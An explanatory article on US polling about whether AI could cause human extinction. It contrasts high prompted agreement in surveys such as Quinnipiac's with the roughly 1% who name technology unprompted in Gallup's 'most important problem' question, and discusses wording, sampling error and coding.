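# Agreement That AI Could Cause Extinction and the Priority People Give It in Polls

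## Two ways of asking the public about extinction from AI

Since 2023 American pollsters have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, and the answers depend heavily on whether the pollster or the respondent raises the subject. In September 2026, 73% of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, 35% named AI among the issues most important to their vote in an AP-NORC research center survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). When Gallup (2026) asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, no more than 1% mentioned technology of any kind in each of seven monthly readings ending in July.

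All three pollsters interviewed American adults within a few months of one another, so their differing figures can hardly be estimates of the same thing. Which figure matters depends on what one wants to know. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI risk, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that elites and institutions set policy on issues the public does not rank high, with little regard for any popular mandate. If they are right, 73% of a country's people could be concerned about AI and still put almost no pressure on their government.

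### The terms

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI kills every human being. Surveys often use a broader definition. In 2023, AI researchers were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. Kestin and Soares (2026) later adapted this question for a lecture audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Quinnipiac's wording is looser still, since something can threaten survival without ending it.

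An extinction statement is a poll item in which the pollster raises the idea that AI could end humanity and asks people whether they agree, how concerned they are or how likely they think it is. Prompted agreement is the share of people who agree, express concern or call the outcome likely. They may never have thought about it before the pollster mentioned it.

Issue salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other issues. Pollsters measure it in two ways. One is to ask an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words. The pollster then sorts the replies into a set of categories, called the code frame. The Economist/YouGov (2026), for example, sorted the answers of 1,403 registered voters in October into 18 categories, from inflation to the media, none of which was AI. An answer of "AI" would have been put under "other" or in a neighboring category.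 The sorting also takes judgment. According to Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026), one person did all of it for an October survey.

A closed list supplies the issues and asks people to choose, rank or rate them. AP-NORC used one to ask whether each issue was important to the respondent's vote. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) points out that the question did not measure how much each issue mattered to that vote. Like an extinction statement, a closed list reminds people of AI, but it presents AI alongside other issues that compete for priority.

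The three opening figures therefore fall as the pollster prompts respondents less. The questions also differ in subject, since only Quinnipiac asked about human survival. Someone who picks AI from a list of issues may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or a child's chatbot, and Gallup's category covers technology in general. So 35% and 1%, if anything, overstate how many people prioritize the risk of extinction.

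### Believing, worrying, ranking, acting

Pollsters can ask people whether they believe a claim, whether it worries them, where they rank it among other problems, and what they have done or would do about it.

Belief comes in degrees, and small changes in a question's wording can change how probable people must think an outcome is before they agree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the 1,321 respondents to the question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%. A researcher who gave that answer could consistently agree that AI *could* cause such an outcome and deny that it is *likely*.

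People can be concerned about as many things as a pollster lists without having to choose between them, and they often are. When YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. In the same survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" (YouGov did not name AI) would cause the end of the human race.

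When people rank issues, they have to choose between them, so anyone who puts AI first must put the cost of living second or lower. Acting on a concern about AI demands more than ranking it, because it takes time, money or a vote that might have gone to someone else. Polls can record only what people say they have done or intend to do.

Suppose a bus driver in Ohio has read a few articles about AI and thinks there is about a one in ten chance that it eventually ends humanity. She tells a pollster that she is somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that extinction is not likely. Asked for the most important problem facing the country, she names grocery prices, because they went up again last week and she thinks a president could do something about them. Given a list of issues, she marks AI and eight others as important to her vote. In November, neither candidate for her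 House seat has mentioned AI, and she votes on health care. She gives AI a different weight in her beliefs, worries, priorities and vote, but she has not changed her mind or contradicted herself. A one in ten chance of everyone dying is frightening, but she took the question about the country's most important problem to be about what is wrong now.

A person can also consider AI a high priority without believing it could cause extinction. Her brother, an illustrator who has lost most of his commissions to image generators, thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, but he names AI as the country's biggest problem and spends his evenings at council meetings opposing a data center.

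Both have counterparts in a real sample. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue. Since the same people answered both questions, differences between pollsters cannot explain the gap.

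By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two issues. If expecting extinction had no bearing on how people rank AI, the overlap would be 6% of 27%, or 1.6%. Allowing for rounding, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to make it a top issue. About two thirds of those who did make it a top issue did not call extinction likely.

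The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong, because a voter who can pick only two issues may leave out one they care a good deal about. Still, these voters called extinction likely and then picked two other issues, which is harder to understand than the choice of the bus driver, who thought it improbable. Perhaps they expect it centuries from now, or think politics can't do anything about it. Or they may have had no firm view and said "likely" only because they were asked.

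### How much a percentage can wobble

Pollsters interview a sample, so their result differs by luck from what they would get if they asked everybody. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of sampling error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a pollster drew the sample again and again, about 95 samples in 100 would give a share within *m* of the true one.

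With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. With 1,000 people and a share of 1%, it is only 0.6 points, which sounds very precise until one counts heads: 1% is ten people, and the margin runs from about four to sixteen. (The formula becomes rough for shares this small. An exact calculation gives a range of about 0.5% to 1.8%.)

Comparing two polls brings in the luck of both. For independent samples the margin for the difference is

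$$m_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

If two polls of 1,000 people each have results near 50%, the results have to differ by about 4.4 points before chance becomes a poor explanation. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the margin is 1.1 points, so the share of people who mention AI could double between two such polls and the change would not be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Actual margins of error are wider than the simple formula gives because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents more heavily so that the whole matches the population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists age, gender, region, race, education and the 2024 presidential vote among the factors it balances. Weighting multiplies the margin by the square root of a number called the "design effect". Marist Poll reports a design effect of 1.82 for 1,289 voters, which raises the margin from 2.7 points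 to 3.7. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) reports a margin of 3.84 points for a sample of 1,000, where the simple formula gives 3.1. Splitting a sample to compare two wordings also widens the margin. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026), the margin was 2 points among all 2,545 adults and 2.8 on questions that only half of them answered.

The formula also assumes a random sample. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. The pollster matches and weights them to resemble the population, trusting that volunteers do not differ from everyone else in ways the weights miss.

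Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 73% and 1%. It matters for changes over time, where a movement of three or four points may be due to chance. Changes in survey method can also affect those comparisons. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos warn that differences from their earlier results may come from the move from telephone interviews to online questionnaires.

### From an open letter to a poll question

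Pollsters began asking regularly about extinction from AI in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

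A sentence that short fits easily into a questionnaire. By July YouGov had put it word for word to 1,001 American voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. Kestin and Soares, who report that result, used the same sentence at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke about his co-written book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed beforehand. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% had agreed. The years and circumstances differ, but the spread shows how much the result depends on who answers, and people who attend a talk about extinction from AI do not represent any larger group.

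It is also unclear what the 70% agreed to. The sentence presupposes that there is a risk and concerns what should be done about it. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand might well agree because they consider even that too high. Respondents also didn't have to choose between AI and other concerns. The sentence lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which few people would call unimportant, and doesn't mention rent or medical bills.

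### The question about 2025

Americans became more uneasy about AI during 2025. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, in Quinnipiac polling covered in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Concern also rose in responses to a YouGov question about AI and the end of the human race, which was repeated over the year.

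Trippenbach and colleagues, writing in November 2025, did not think that fear of catastrophe was growing. They reported that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls, while some polls showed more worry about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes. Online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the 2023 letter and statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In their own test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper makes a rival explanation of the 2025 rise a serious one, although it is arguing for a campaign strategy and its test concerns what might move people to act, which may not be what changed their opinions in 2025.

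Perhaps more people came to fear that AI would end humanity, and this made them warier of AI in general. Or perhaps they turned against AI because they worried about its effects on work, school and their children, and then also said yes when a pollster asked about extinction. Prompted agreement rises in either case, so a rise doesn't show which explanation is right. If fear of extinction drove the change, agreement about extinction should have risen at least as fast as concern about everyday harms, and more people should have begun to mention extinction unprompted. If everyday worries drove it, those worries should have risen first or most, and few people should still mention extinction when they describe in their own words what bothers them about AI.

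## Polls that put an extinction statement to people

In September 2026 Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac University each polled Americans on the danger AI poses to human beings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Many respondents had probably heard such warnings already.

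The three pollsters asked people for different judgments, though. A pollster can use an extinction statement to ask whether AI could end humanity, how likely that is, how concerned people are about it, or whether preventing it should be a priority. People can answer these questions differently without contradicting themselves, so the results should differ by type of question even if every pollster interviewed the same people.

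### Possible or likely

The claim that AI *could* end humanity is the easiest of these to accept, because disagreeing means feeling sure that a technology still in development never could. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 76% of voters said that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Those voters may have thought the outcome probable or very unlikely.

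Politico asked people to rate the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for the poll on September 13–15, 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". According to Landymore, another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

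The top three answers add up to 63%, or 37% without "moderate", so the result depends a good deal on what that word means to people. People treat a one in ten chance of dying in surgery as far more serious than a one in ten chance of rain. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still expect that it won't.

Two headlines presented these estimates of risk as fear, although a person can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. Landymore's described a majority as "terrified", and Common Dreams titled its article on the same answers *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but did not choose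 the pause.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked about likelihood more directly. The survey of 1,770 adults on October 23–27, 2025, asked how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Of those surveyed, 20% said this was very likely and 34% somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. The other 47% called it unlikely, but only 14% said "not likely at all".

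In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but other answers in the same questionnaire make that figure hard to take at face value. Just before the predictions, Yahoo/YouGov asked what effect AI would have on humanity as a whole, and 47% said mostly negative. At least 6% of the sample therefore thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

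Of the five predictions, the destruction of humanity had the smallest majority calling it likely. Between 60% and 64% thought each of the other four likely: that AI would help with problems such as curing cancer, that it would manage any intellectual task a human can, that it would never surpass human intelligence, and that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The last two seem hard to reconcile, but 61% called one likely and 63% the other, so at least 24% must have thought both likely.

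The poll also gave no "not sure" option for the predictions, although 13% had chosen that answer when asked about AI's effect on humanity. If 13% had chosen it for the prediction about destruction, and had come proportionally from both sides, "likely" would have fallen to 46%, too low to support the headline about a majority.

Asking for a number avoids some of this trouble. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit close to the effective altruism movement (which treats AI risk as a major cause), polled American adults online on June 2–3, 2023, and asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It analyzed 2,407 responses and used a statistical model to adjust them to the makeup of the adult population. The average estimate was 26%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it well above the median of 15%. The most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated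 13% of the population would have said exactly zero.

If "likely" means more likely than not, the Yahoo result implies that the median American put the chance above 50% in October 2025, up from 15% some two years earlier. Yahoo set no deadline, and opinion may have changed between the polls. But a rise that large seems less plausible than many people saying "somewhat likely" about something they would give a one in five chance. That would also help explain why some people called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. The Argument's poll in the spring of 2026, in which 27% of voters called extinction likely, also supports this explanation.

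Asking for percentages also has problems. In an earlier 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities offered verbal answers to a question about extinction from AI, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". In June, when the answers were percentages, half the population put the chance at about 15% or more. Unless the two questions set very different deadlines, most of that difference must come from the change of format. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents might not grasp what the probabilities imply, and that the answer options could sway them considerably. Someone with no settled estimate may well see 15 as a modest number on a scale from 0 to 100, even though a 15% chance of human extinction is not small.

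### What it means to be "concerned"

The highest figure of September 2026 came from a Quinnipiac University Poll question about concern. It found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The statement is about as mild as an extinction statement can be, because it covers only future systems and a threat they "could potentially" pose.

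People can be concerned about something because they think it will probably happen or because they think it would be terrible if it did. The parents of a toddler may be very concerned about the neighbor's swimming pool, and put up a fence, even though they know the child is very unlikely to drown in it. If a pollster asked how concerned they were, they could honestly answer "very", but anyone who read that answer as a forecast would be badly wrong.

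One way to make this precise is to suppose that people report concern when the chance of an event, *p*, multiplied by how bad it would be, *B*, passes some threshold *T*. They are then concerned whenever

$$p > \frac{T}{B}$$

On this model, people are concerned about lost luggage only if its probability *p* is fairly large, because its badness *B* is small. The end of humanity has such an enormous *B* that even a tiny *p* is enough to concern them. Asking people whether they are concerned about extinction is therefore close to asking whether they think it is possible at all.

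The results partly fit the model. The 73% who were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll is close to the 76% who told the AI Policy Institute's pollster that AI could eventually threaten human existence. The 25% who were not concerned is close to the 22% who had told Public First about two weeks earlier that the risk was very small or absent. In Quinnipiac's poll, "concerned" seems to mostly mean "would not rule out the risk".

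However, changing the wording without changing the size of *B* affects people's answers a lot, and it should barely affect them if they really reasoned this way. YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth. It found that 14% were very concerned and 26% somewhat concerned, a total of 41% after rounding, while 45% were not concerned. More people took neither side than in Quinnipiac's poll, but leaving them out of both polls still gives 48% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac.

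Some of that gap may reflect the news of September, and some the difference between "will cause the end" and "could potentially threaten". The phrase "a technology" plausibly had an effect as well. When YouGov named AI in an otherwise similar question in April 2023, 46% were concerned, five points more than for "a technology" three years later. This is surprising because the broader question should produce the higher figure. Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race has reason to be concerned that a technology will, and so does anyone who worries about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end the human race.

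Respondents who read "a technology" have to think of a dangerous one themselves, and many apparently don't. When the question names AI, they don't have to, and the name also brings to mind films and headlines about it. The survey that asked about "a technology" was also about technology in general, from computers to television, which is a less ominous setting than a questionnaire about AI. In that survey, 62% of respondents said technology had been good for their own lives.

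The answer options can also skew responses to a question about concern. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* found that 69% of 1,509 adults interviewed between July 30 and August 4, 2025, were extremely, very or somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". The only unconcerned answer was "not at all", though people could also say they were unfamiliar with the topic, and 5% did. Someone slightly bothered by the idea, who would have picked "not so concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll, had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". The share extremely or very concerned was 41%, close to Quinnipiac's 38% for "very". Verasight's question was also about domination rather than extinction, though the two ideas often appear together.

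Even when the wording is clear, people may be worried about different events. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. So many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists using chatbots or governments using drone swarms. Researchers who warn of extinction are usually also worried about an AI system acting against everyone's wishes.

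CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to that danger, reporting that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But harm to people covers much more than extinction, such as a robot injuring a warehouse worker or an agent emptying someone's bank account. Respondents could worry about all of these harms and still think extinction absurd, so it would be a mistake to count the CBS result as a third measurement of what Politico and Quinnipiac asked about.

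### Should it be a priority?

Three days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, Rethink Priorities asked the public about it. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Rethink Priorities also asked the same respondents whether they *supported* the statement, randomizing the order of the two questions, and found that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. The change in wording made little difference, though respondents may have matched their second answer to their first to be consistent.

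In the same poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" at most about negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Since 59% agreed with the statement, at least 27% must have agreed with it while worrying little. These answers are compatible, because a person can want a government to guard against asteroids without worrying much about them. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement might not support policies that would give AI risk the attention pandemics and nuclear weapons get.

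*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll of September 2026 considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, and majorities also attached great importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could give high priority to all of these goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the results on human control and workers in a single line.

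Human control is a broader subject than extinction, and a truck driver who wants it may be thinking of driverless trucks. Still, the answers to AP-NORC's question show that people can tell more important goals from less important ones even when they don't have to choose. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer gave competition with China the same rating.

### The questions side by side

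The table below groups the polls by the judgment respondents had to make. The column for the strongest answer leaves out everyone who chose a milder one, such as "somewhat" or "moderate".

| Judgment | Statement | Poll | Sample | Headline result | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | AI could eventually threaten human existence | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 76% | – |
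| Size of risk | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, via The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% at least moderate | 17% almost certain |
| Likely | AI will destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% | 20% very likely |
| Likely | AI will cause extinction by 2100 | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 adults | median chance 15% | – |
| Concerned | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | adults | 73% | 38% very |
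| Concerned | AI models will act on their own to harm people | CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | most | – |
| Concerned | AI dominating humans | Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | 69% | 21% extremely |
| Concerned | A technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% | 14% very |
| Priority | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 70% | – |
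| Priority | The same sentence | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 adults | 59% | – |
| Priority | Government should keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, via Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | adults | about 80% extremely or very important | – |

The headline results for questions that name AI range from 53% to about 80%. The lowest comes from the only question that explicitly asked people whether AI *will* destroy humanity. Questions worded with "could", "concerned" or "priority" all got higher percentages. One would expect this order if many people think extinction is unlikely but possible. The differences can't precisely measure the effect of wording, because the dates, samples and answer scales also vary. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that randomly assigned the question types to people interviewed in the same week.

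The shares choosing the strongest answer also vary, but three of the five are between 17% and 21%, even though one measures risk, one likelihood and one concern. The share answering "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll is well above that range. Quinnipiac offered only one milder form of concern and nothing stronger, whereas Verasight offered "extremely" above "very".

### Whether the sponsor matters

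Two of the sponsors with polls on these subjects, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Politico, CBS News, Yahoo and AP-NORC are in the news business or work for it, and Quinnipiac is a university. Readers may naturally suspect that polls paid for by campaigners produce the results those campaigners want.

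The Center for AI Safety's statement is the only one that both a campaigning sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, and another pollster, Rethink Priorities, put to Americans. The AI Policy Institute's poll found 70% agreement, compared with 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll about a month earlier. Chance would explain a difference of about 3.5 points with samples of these sizes. But one pollster interviewed voters and the other all adults, and only Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer. Among its respondents who took a side, 69% agreed, so the difference in answer options could account for nearly the whole gap without any bias from the sponsor. Rethink Priorities is also not an ideal comparison, because it has ties to a movement that worries about AI.

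A looser comparison is between the institute's 76% for "could eventually threaten human existence" and Quinnipiac's 73% for concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which were measured three years apart. If the public grew more alarmed in between, a neutral pollster asking in 2023 would have found less than 73%, and the institute's figure would look a little high.

Support for a pause can vary widely even in polls that no campaigner was involved in. In September 2026, Politico found that 48% favored a pause when the alternative was to continue for the sake of AI's benefits. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options. Slowing down drew 47%, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Fewer people chose a full stop when they could choose a milder form of caution, so a sponsor that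 wants a large number for a pause can get it honestly by leaving out the option to slow down.

There is little sign that the AI Policy Institute's poll was dishonest, and only thin evidence that it produced higher figures than polls with matching wording. The highest share expressing concern about human survival came from a university's poll. Campaigners probably have more influence through the questions they choose to ask and the results they publicize. The same caution applies to news organizations, which also benefit from striking numbers.

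### The people in the middle

Most respondents to these polls neither clearly fear extinction nor clearly dismiss it, though reports tend to divide the country into those two groups. In the Yahoo poll, 34% called the destruction of humanity somewhat likely and 32% not very likely, so two thirds of the sample chose one of the two mild answers. A small shift in wording or mood could move many of them from one answer to the other and turn a minority into a majority, with hardly anyone changing their mind by much.

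These polls show that few people dismiss the risk outright. In September 2026, only 11% of adults told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all about a threat to human survival, and no more than 22% told Public First that the risk was very small or absent. A politician who treats the idea as a joke disagrees with most of the public. The polls give a much less certain estimate of how many people believe that AI will end humanity. Going by the strongest answers, perhaps a fifth do, though some of those answers come from people who had never considered the matter until a pollster raised it.

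## Polls that ask for the most important problem in people's own words

Anyone who answers "AI" to an open-ended question must have thought of it without prompting. In the best-known American example, Gallup asks every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Very few people give an answer related to technology. How much that means depends on how Gallup converts answers into percentages and whether it counts some answers about AI under other headings.

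### From an answer to a percentage

Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults a month by phone, though it interviewed 1,200 in July 2026. It dials numbers at random and makes sure at least 80% of respondents are on cell phones. In the spring and summer of 2026, it asked about the most important problem fourth or fifth in the interview, before a series of questions about the economy that might otherwise have led people to think of the economy.

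People may name more than one problem. Gallup sorts their answers into categories, and in September 2026 it had 48 named ones, plus "other" and "no opinion". Someone who says that everything costs too much and Congress only fights would presumably count once under the cost of living and once under "The government/Poor leadership". Gallup then weights the sample and calculates the share of people who mentioned each category.

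The shares add up to more than 100% because one person can count in several categories. In September 2026 they came to 133%, an average of 1.33 categories per respondent. Since everyone counts in at least one category, even if only "no opinion", at most 33% counted in two or more and at least 67% counted in exactly one. Gallup therefore has no record of the problem most respondents would have put second.

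Gallup has called the answers "top-of-mind responses", and they can shift a lot. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem. But a problem can get worse without more people naming it. Between February and July 2020, the share who rated economic conditions as poor rose from 9% to 33%, while the share who named an economic problem as the most important fell from 11% to 9%. Americans were still worried about the economy in the first months of the pandemic, but they presumably put something else first. So a low share doesn't show that people are unconcerned about a subject, only that few of them think of it first.

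### The technology category

None of Gallup's 48 answer categories is AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running record of the question, shows that 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category in September 2026. In the same poll, 30% named the government and 13% named the cost of living.

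The table below compares the technology category with the two larger categories in selected months. "Under 0.5" means that at least one person gave such an answer but the share was too small to round up to 1%.

| Month | Technology (%) | Government (%) | Cost of living (%) | Other non-economic (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | under 0.5 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 144 |
| March 2025 | under 0.5 | 27 | 9 | 7 | 134 |
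| October 2025 | under 0.5 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 135 |
| December 2025 | 1 | 26 | 11 | 4 | 143 |
| February 2026 | under 0.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 135 |
| April 2026 | 1 | 28 | 11 | 5 | 134 |
| July 2026 | under 0.5 | 28 | 11 | 4 | 133 |
| August 2026 | 1 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 135 |
| September 2026 | 1 | 30 | 13 | 5 | 133 |

According to Gallup (2025), less than 0.5% of respondents named technology as the most important problem in each month from October 2024 to March 2025. The share reached 1% in four of the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026 and never reached 2%.

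The evidence for 2023 and most of 2024 is thinner. One of the reasons listed under *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is that all technology issues together had stayed under 0.5% for three years. A better source is a separate survey from Washington University in St. Louis, which asked a nearly identical question in six rounds between October 2023 and May 2025. In *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, Shin (2025) analyzed answers to that question from 10,492 people.

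Shin counted specific terms instead of sorting answers into broad categories, and the shares were much smaller. "Inflation" led every round with only 6.1% to 7.5%. "Immigration" never exceeded 2.7%, with "illegal immigration" counted separately, whereas Gallup's single immigration category stood at 21% in October 2024. Merging similar answers makes an issue look bigger. AI is not among the 22 terms Shin names as having made the top 20 in at least one round, though "fascism" and "Elon Musk" are. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a term needed only about 0.5% to make the top 20.

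### A handful of respondents

If ten people in a sample of 1,000 (1%) give the same answer, the simple formula gives a margin of error of 0.6 points. Gallup's actual margin is wider because of weighting. It reports 4 points for samples of about 1,000, while the formula gives 3.1 for a share near 50%. Widening the margin for 1% in the same proportion gives about 0.8 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.8%.

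Gallup also rounds its figures, so a published 1% can be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, or roughly five to fifteen people in a sample of 1,000. A single respondent could therefore account for the difference between "under 0.5" and "1" in the table.

In July 2026, about three of Gallup's 1,200 respondents were in the technology category after weighting, going by the order of the rows in Gallup's breakdown. The May figures in Gallup (2026) also come to about three, out of 1,001. In March 2025, everyone who gave such an answer was a woman under 55 with a college degree who identified as an independent. There were at most five of these women, which is too few to conclude that men and Republicans don't worry about technology.

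When so few people name technology, a change in a single month can't be interpreted, but several months together are slightly more informative. The share naming technology was 1% in both August and September 2026, around the time that warnings about AI were getting unusual attention in the news. If Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of those months, between 10 and 30 of some 2,000 respondents named technology, compared with at most 11 of some 3,200 in May, June and July. Chance could easily explain the difference if the August and September count was 10, but it is a poor explanation if the count was 20, which would mean the share roughly tripled. The percentages are rounded too coarsely to show which count is closer.

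The same approach shows that mentions of technology cannot have risen by much more than one percentage point between the start and end of 2025, even allowing for sampling error. They stayed under 0.5% from January to March, and the three readings from October to December average at most 0.8%. A small rise could have gone unnoticed, but a rise as large as the 11 points Quinnipiac recorded on a prompted question about harm from AI would have been obvious.

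Some forecasters expect the category to grow. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* estimated 1.15% for the end of 2025, close to the 1% that Gallup later found in December. For January 2028, 96 forecasters on the site estimated 11.7%, which is about twelve times the latest reading and more than immigration had in September 2026.

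### Answers about AI in other categories

Gallup's technology category may miss some of the people who had AI in mind. If someone says that AI will take everybody's job, Gallup could count the answer under technology, under "Unemployment/Jobs", or under both. An answer about tech billionaires doing as they please might go under "Corporate corruption". An unusual answer, such as machines replacing the human race, could end up in "other".

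The July 2026 breakdown allows a rough estimate of how many. After weighting, about 3 people were under technology, 10 under unemployment, 5 under corporate corruption and 46 under "other". If all of them were talking about AI and nobody was counted twice, the total would be 64 people, or 5.3% of the sample. The same calculation for May gives 6.5%.

Those totals are far too high to be realistic, since people worried about unemployment long before chatbots existed. If instead a tenth of the "other" answers and a quarter of those under unemployment and corporate corruption were about AI, that would add about 8 people to the original 3. The total of 11 would be more than triple the original count but just under 1% of the sample, so it would still appear in Gallup's table as 1%.

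This estimate has two problems. First, "other" was unusually large in February 2026, at 9%, before dropping to 3% in March. The four categories together came to about 12% in February, which left more room for uncounted answers about AI. Second, Gallup could also have put answers about AI in one of the large categories. It may well count a complaint that Congress won't regulate AI under government, where it put 331 people's answers in July, and it could count a complaint about data centers driving up electricity bills under the cost of living. So 5.3% is an upper limit only for the categories most likely to contain uncounted answers about AI. Calculating a strict upper limit would require reading the original answers.

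Still, if Gallup had been counting large numbers of AI answers under other categories as the public grew more uneasy, some of the small categories should have grown, and they didn't. Unemployment was at 2% in every month from October 2024 to March 2025 and between 1% and 3% from October 2025 to September 2026. "Other" was 7% in March 2025 and 5% in September 2026. Gallup also uses narrow categories. It had one for the response to natural disasters in late 2024, which 1% mentioned that October, and it has kept "School shootings" as a separate category through many months in which nobody gave that answer. If 5% of Americans began saying "AI", Gallup would probably give it a category.

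### Room for five problems

The most serious objection to using Gallup's figure is that people may care a lot about AI but consider another problem more important. Pollsters can test this by letting people name several problems.

In December 2025 AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name, in their own words, up to five problems facing the United States and the world that they would like the government to work on in 2026. Twenty-seven people, or 3% of those who gave a usable answer, named a problem that AP-NORC coded as "Technology/social media/AI".

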